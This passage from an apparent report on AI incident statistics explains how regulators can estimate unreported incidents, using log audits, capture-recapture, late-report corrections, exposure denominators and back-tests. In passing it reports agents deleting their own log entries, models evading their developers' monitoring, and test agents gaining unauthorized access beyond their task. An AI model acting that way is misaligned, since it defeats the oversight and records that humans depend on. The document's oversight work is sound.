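The bias can be extreme. If whistleblowers reveal ten incidents and only one is among the register's 60, the formula gives 600. It would be better to add the other nine to the known total and not use the formula. Outside researchers are probably the most useful of these sources for agent intrusions, since they found several of the 2026 cases before the developer announced them. Apart from an occasional whistleblower, none of the four sources is likely to reveal much about a model that deceives its developer internally.

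CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has proposed collecting mandatory, voluntary and public reports under one framework. This would produce several lists with the same definitions, making it much easier to match incidents across them. The authority would have to record every channel through which it heard of an incident, because deleting duplicates on arrival would erase the overlap between the lists.

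### Auditing a random sample of logs

The most direct way to find unreported incidents is to look for them in a random sample of a developer's logs. Suppose its agents complete a million runs in a quarter, and an auditor reads 10,000 of them at random and finds 20 incidents, each in a separate run. Scaling up to all million runs gives an estimate of 2,000 incidents, with a range of about 1,200 to 3,100.

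The auditor then checks how many of the 20 incidents the developer detected and reported. If it detected 12, its detection rate is 60%. If it reported 9 of those 12, it reports 75% of what it detects, and its overall reporting propensity is 9/20, or 45%. A regulator can use this breakdown, which a triangle cannot provide, to decide whether to demand better monitoring or stricter reporting. With only 20 incidents, the propensity is uncertain, and anything from 26% to 66% would be plausible.

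A random sample is also an ideal second list for capture-recapture, because the auditor draws runs without regard to what the developer reported, so the two lists are independent. If the register holds 900 of this developer's incidents and the audit found 20, of which 9 are in the register, the estimated total is 900 × 20 / 9 = 2,000, the same as before.

The audit requires much more access than developers normally give:

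- a complete list of runs, including training, testing and internal use, from which the auditor can draw without the developer's help
- full logs of the selected runs, kept until the audit is over
- the developer's internal incident records, to measure detection
- the confidential state register, to measure reporting

The auditor must also apply the register's definition of an incident. Otherwise, a low reporting propensity could just mean that most of the incidents the auditor counted weren't reportable. Logs alone may not be enough to identify injuries, because they record the model's output but not what the user did next.

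Logs can be incomplete too. Theodoro points out that tamper protection shows that nobody altered an entry, but not that the system recorded every action. Agents have also deleted their own log entries, sometimes without being asked. A counter that numbers every action would reveal such gaps if no action could bypass it.

Rare incidents are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic found three incidents when it reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests. If each incident occurred in a single run, a random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have had about an 80% chance of containing none. Even with no incidents in the sample, the usual 95% upper limit on the incident rate would be about 3 per 10,000 runs, so a million runs could still include about 300 incidents.

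An auditor can find more incidents by sampling suspicious runs more heavily. Suppose an automatic screen flags 10,000 of the million runs. The auditor reads 2,000 of these and finds 40 incidents, which implies 200 among all the flagged runs. The auditor also reads 8,000 of the 990,000 unflagged runs and finds one more incident, which implies about 124 among all the unflagged runs. Skipping the unflagged runs would have missed more than a third of the estimated total. But the estimate for unflagged runs rests on a single incident, and the true number could be anything from 3 to about 690.

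Auditors also miss incidents. One way to measure how often is to add known examples to the sample without telling the auditors. If they catch 45 of 50 planted examples, they find about 90% of incidents, and the estimate for the first sample rises from 20 to about 22. The planted examples have to be as hard to spot as the real ones, or the correction will be too small. False alarms need a separate check, ideally by a second person who examines every suspected incident.

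Alternatively, two auditors can read the same runs without consulting each other. If one finds 16 incidents, the other finds 15, and 12 of these are found by both, capture-recapture estimates the total as 16 × 15 / 12 = 20. Together they found 19, so they probably missed one. This estimate will be too low if both overlook the same subtle incidents, which is likely if they have similar training or use the same AI model to search the logs. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) addresses a similar problem that epidemiologists face with imperfect diagnoses.

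The missed incidents also affect the estimated propensity. If the auditor found 20 incidents, of which 9 had been reported, and missed 2 that the developer had also overlooked, the propensity is 9/22, or 41%, instead of 9/20, or 45%. The correction could be much larger for deception, since a model that evades its developer's monitoring may also evade the auditor.

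## Turning the estimate into a rate and testing it

Even when an incident count allows for late and missing reports, it can rise because people are using AI systems more, rather than because the systems are failing more often. In the four-quarter example, the chain ladder's estimate rose from 124 incidents in Q3 to 135 in Q4. If there were 1.1 billion sessions in Q3 and 1.2 billion in Q4, the rate was about 113 incidents per billion sessions in both quarters, so heavier use accounts for the entire rise.

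The **exposure** is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, measured here in sessions. Developers can usually measure it as soon as a quarter ends, but incident reports are still arriving then, so the analyst has to correct the count before dividing it by the exposure. Dividing the raw counts of 99 and 54 by the sessions gives 90 and then 45 per billion, which makes AI look twice as safe after three months.

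### Choosing a denominator

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) compares three units of exposure for AI in hospitals. The smallest is a single model output, but one hospital stay can trigger hundreds of these, most of them unseen. The largest is a patient encounter in which any AI was active. Hospitals can estimate the number of these encounters from existing records, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one. The third is a decision that a clinician makes in response to an AI recommendation. This probably fits the question best, but most health record systems don't log it.

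Other AI systems present similar choices:

| Denominator | Who holds the figures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Developers, some of which publish totals | Someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who runs agents all day |
| Queries or messages | Developers | A one-line answer counts the same as a ten-hour task |
| Tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) | Developers | Models that reason at length use far more of them on the same task |
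| Agent hours | Developers and the businesses running the agents | A faster agent does more in an hour |
| Evaluation runs | Developers and outside testers | Runs differ in length, difficulty and safeguards |
| Miles driven | Vehicle operators; California collects them for test vehicles | Highway miles are easier than city miles |

Self-driving cars come closest to having a settled denominator, since California requires companies that test them to report both collisions and miles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that incident counts were flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles fell slightly each month. The study attributes the counts to growing deployment rather than worsening safety. That may be right, but if the rate had stayed constant, a trend at least as strong would still appear by chance about 27% of the time. Changes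 in the rate of severe crashes are even harder to detect because those crashes are rare. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) estimates that demonstrating a difference in safety would take hundreds of millions of miles.

When exposure hasn't been measured, researchers use proxies, some of which are only distantly related to it. For deepfakes, the public health study used the stars that GitHub users had given to eight popular tools, halving each star's weight every two years. Stars measure interest in a tool but don't show how many deepfakes people made with it.

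### How the choice can reverse a trend

These invented figures give two opposite answers to whether AI became safer:

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated incidents | 120 | 180 | +50% |
| Users | 40 million | 50 million | +25% |
| Messages | 12 billion | 24 billion | +100% |
| Incidents per million users | 3.0 | 3.6 | +20% |
| Incidents per billion messages | 10.0 | 7.5 | −25% |

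Both rates are correct. The risk per message fell, but the average user sent 480 messages instead of 300 and so faced more risk over the year. An engineer comparing two versions of a model needs the rate per message, while a regulator worried about harm to the public should probably look at the rate per user.

Either rate can hide a change in how people use AI. Suppose that agents caused 20 of last year's incidents and 90 of this year's, and that agent hours grew from 10 million to 30 million. The agents' rate rose from 2 to 3 incidents per million hours, a 50% increase, while the overall rate per message fell by a quarter. It's safer to split the incidents by type of use and divide each group's count by its own exposure.

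In real data, the direction of change in the incident rate has so far been more consistent than its size. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combined several measures of incidents into one index and several measures of usage into another. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.) From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When they divided entries in the AI Incident Database by business spending on AI models, the rate fell by 91%. When they divided OpenAI's content moderation actions by ChatGPT messages, it fell by only 12.5%, though that comparison covers a single year.

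The 91% comes from a poor match, because most of the incidents involve consumers and the spending is by businesses. The OpenAI pair covers the same company on both sides, but moderation actions also rise when a company looks harder for violations. Late reports explain little of the overall fall. Raising the 2025 incident index by a fifth, roughly as much as the AI Index's 2023 count grew between editions, would raise incidents per unit of use from 20% to only 24% of the 2023 level. Unreported incidents could matter more, and Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing. But to explain the entire fall, the share of incidents that are reported would have to have dropped by about four-fifths.

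Harm can also grow while the rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that US users had 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. It estimates that the chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. The levels are doubtful because the researchers took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests and applied it to every chatbot. Those tests used deliberately challenging conversations, which ordinary conversations may not resemble. The estimated fall in the rate also comes entirely from OpenAI's tests.

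### Incidents per test run

Anthropic's review of its security tests is a rare case with a published denominator. Anthropic found unauthorized access in six of 141,006 runs, or 4.3 per 100,000. Four of the six involved the same organization, so the company counted three incidents, or 2.1 per 100,000. The 95% Poisson interval for three observed events is 0.62 to 8.77 expected events, or 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000 runs.

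These rates were out of date within six weeks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the company later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the July search had missed. The incident happened in January, at least 221 days before publication, which is a longer delay than in any dated case among the 12 intrusions described above. The total is now four incidents and seven runs, but outsiders can't update the rate because Anthropic's summary doesn't give the size of the missed set.

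Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is 0.8 per 100 million, about 2,600 times lower than the July rate. In most of those transcripts, the model presumably had little opportunity to break into anything, so the lower rate is not very informative. The July denominator may also be too large, since all four incidents arose in tests built by one outside partner. If only 2,000 of the 141,006 runs took place in that partner's misconfigured environments, the rate there was 300 affected runs per 100,000.

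The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, a far higher rate than Anthropic's. Much of the gap probably exists because AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, and some of its prompts misled them into believing they had to go beyond the intended task to solve it.

AISI's overall rate also depends on how often it ran each model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. The usual margin of error, which is calculated for independent runs, would be too small here because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

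Neither rate applies to public use. Both organizations ran the models without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and Anthropic believes its standard safeguards would have stopped the behavior. The models were also told to break into a target, and Anthropic reports that each affected run took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Applying 4.3 per 100,000 to a billion ordinary chats would give 43,000 intrusions, which is absurd. Other differences could make the public rate higher, since members of the public sometimes misuse models deliberately and give agents access to real accounts. The rates are more useful as a baseline for later runs of the same tests under the same conditions.

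### Back-testing the estimate

An estimate of late reports is a forecast, so an analyst can check it against the reports that later arrive. Stoner and colleagues' rolling test on COVID-19 deaths worked this way. For an incident register, the steps are:

1. Pick a past date and remove every report and amendment that arrived after it. In the triangle, this hides the latest diagonals.
2. Estimate the ultimate counts again from what remains. Any choice that depends on later knowledge, such as leaving out a quarter that turned out to be unusual, is off limits.
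3. Compare each estimate with the number of reports that arrived by a fixed age, such as one year.
4. Move the date forward by a quarter and repeat.

An older register might produce these (invented) results for the newest quarter at each date:

| Test | Estimate | 95% range | Reports within a year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 70–122 | 100 | −4% |
| 2 | 115 | 87–143 | 110 | +5% |
| 3 | 102 | 75–129 | 120 | −15% |
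| 4 | 98 | 72–124 | 130 | −25% |
| 5 | 105 | 78–132 | 140 | −25% |
| 6 | 108 | 80–136 | 135 | −20% |

The average error, or bias, is −14%. The range contained the later count in four of six tests, a coverage of 67% instead of 95%. The analyst should record both, because errors of +30% and −30% average out to zero bias. The width of the range matters too, because a wide enough range always contains the later count. In this example, the estimates went from roughly right to consistently low, which suggests that reporting slowed.

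Six tests are too few to be sure about coverage. If the tests were independent, sound 95% ranges would miss two or more times in about 3% of cases, and ranges that really cover only 80% of outcomes would still contain all six outcomes about a quarter of the time. But neighboring tests share most of their data, so they are not independent.

The analyst also can't use a test with a one-year horizon to assess the newest delays, because the result takes a year to arrive. California's register opened in January 2026, so incidents from the last quarter of that year won't complete their fourth development period until the end of September 2027.

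A back-test can't detect incidents that nobody ever reports, because they are missing from both the estimate and the later count. In the example of the carmaker with the data fault, a back-test run before the backlog arrived would have found no error, although the register was missing 40 of every 140 crashes.

### Publishing the result

Readers need to be able to tell which numbers the office counted and which it assumed. For Q4 of the four-quarter example, the published estimate might look like this:

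| Item | Q4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by 31 December | 54 | Counted in the register |
| IBNR | 81 (46–116) | Chain ladder, assuming unchanged delays |
| Ultimate count | 135 (100–170) | Sum of the two rows above |
| All incidents, including those never reported | 125–425 | Assumes that developers report 40% to 80% |
| Exposure | 1.2 billion sessions | Developers' own figures |
| Ultimate count per billion sessions | 113 (83–142) | Ultimate count divided by exposure |
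| All incidents per billion sessions | 104–354 | All incidents divided by exposure |

The rows for all incidents have no central figure because the register contains no evidence for choosing one propensity over another. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* grades evidence as direct measurement, a combination of proxies, or expert judgment, and gives no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. An office could add those grades to the last column. The back-test results belong directly below the table, so that readers can see how often ranges like these have been wrong.

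The office should also keep a log of revisions. The chain ladder would have estimated 117 incidents for Q3 at the end of September, and by the end of December it gave 124. The office would record that about two of the seven extra incidents came from reports arriving faster than expected, and the other five from the first data on growth in the fourth development period. Corrected dates, new definitions and revised exposure figures need entries too. Without a log, someone who saw Anthropic's count go from six runs to seven couldn't tell whether the increase came from worse model behavior or a better search by the company.

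### What outsiders need to repeat the estimate

To run a chain ladder, an outsider needs only the number of incidents for each combination of occurrence quarter and report quarter. Checking for changed definitions, slow detection and backlogs takes a few more fields for each incident:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Identifier for the underlying event | Counting each failure once |
| Quarter of occurrence | Row of the triangle |
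| Quarter of first report | Column of the triangle |
| Legal clause, and whether the report was mandatory | Continuing the series after the law changes |
| Quarter of detection | Separating slow detection from slow reporting |
| Code standing for the developer | Finding a backlog at one company |

The office would also have to publish total exposure for each quarter. It should release the file on a fixed date, include quarters with no reports, and note any change in its forms or its own backlog. It also has to keep old releases available, because a back-test on the current file would use amendments made after the date being tested.

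The most serious objection to publishing this file is that readers could identify the companies. Only a few developers have to report, so a news story about one incident could reveal which code belongs to which company, and readers could then look up the rest of that company's record. Hiding small counts wouldn't work, because with five reports a quarter the cells of the triangle would average 2, 2, 0.8 and 0.2, and a rule that hid every count below five would leave the table almost blank.

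Publication could also warn an attacker that a developer had noticed a theft of model weights. Dates given only by quarter reveal little, and the office could delay each release by six months while still publishing its own estimate on time.

Developers might respond to publicity by deciding that fewer incidents qualify. The large number of breach reports that Dutch companies file confidentially suggests this risk is real. But NHTSA names companies in its public crash files and still receives reports, under threat of daily fines. For a company that delays for months, those fines would be far larger than a one-time penalty.

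Exposure figures are commercially sensitive. Publishing only a total for all developers protects them partly, but if two companies dominate the market, each can subtract its own usage and closely estimate the other's. An index that sets the first quarter to 100 would hide the totals, but outsiders could then follow only the trend in the rate, not its level.

On balance, the offices should publish the exposure index and the counts by quarter and legal clause. Others could use these data to repeat the chain ladder and the back-test, and the data reveal little about any company unless the register is nearly empty. In that case, half-yearly counts would be safer. The developer codes and detection dates are riskier to publish, so the offices could share them only with vetted researchers who agree to keep them confidential.
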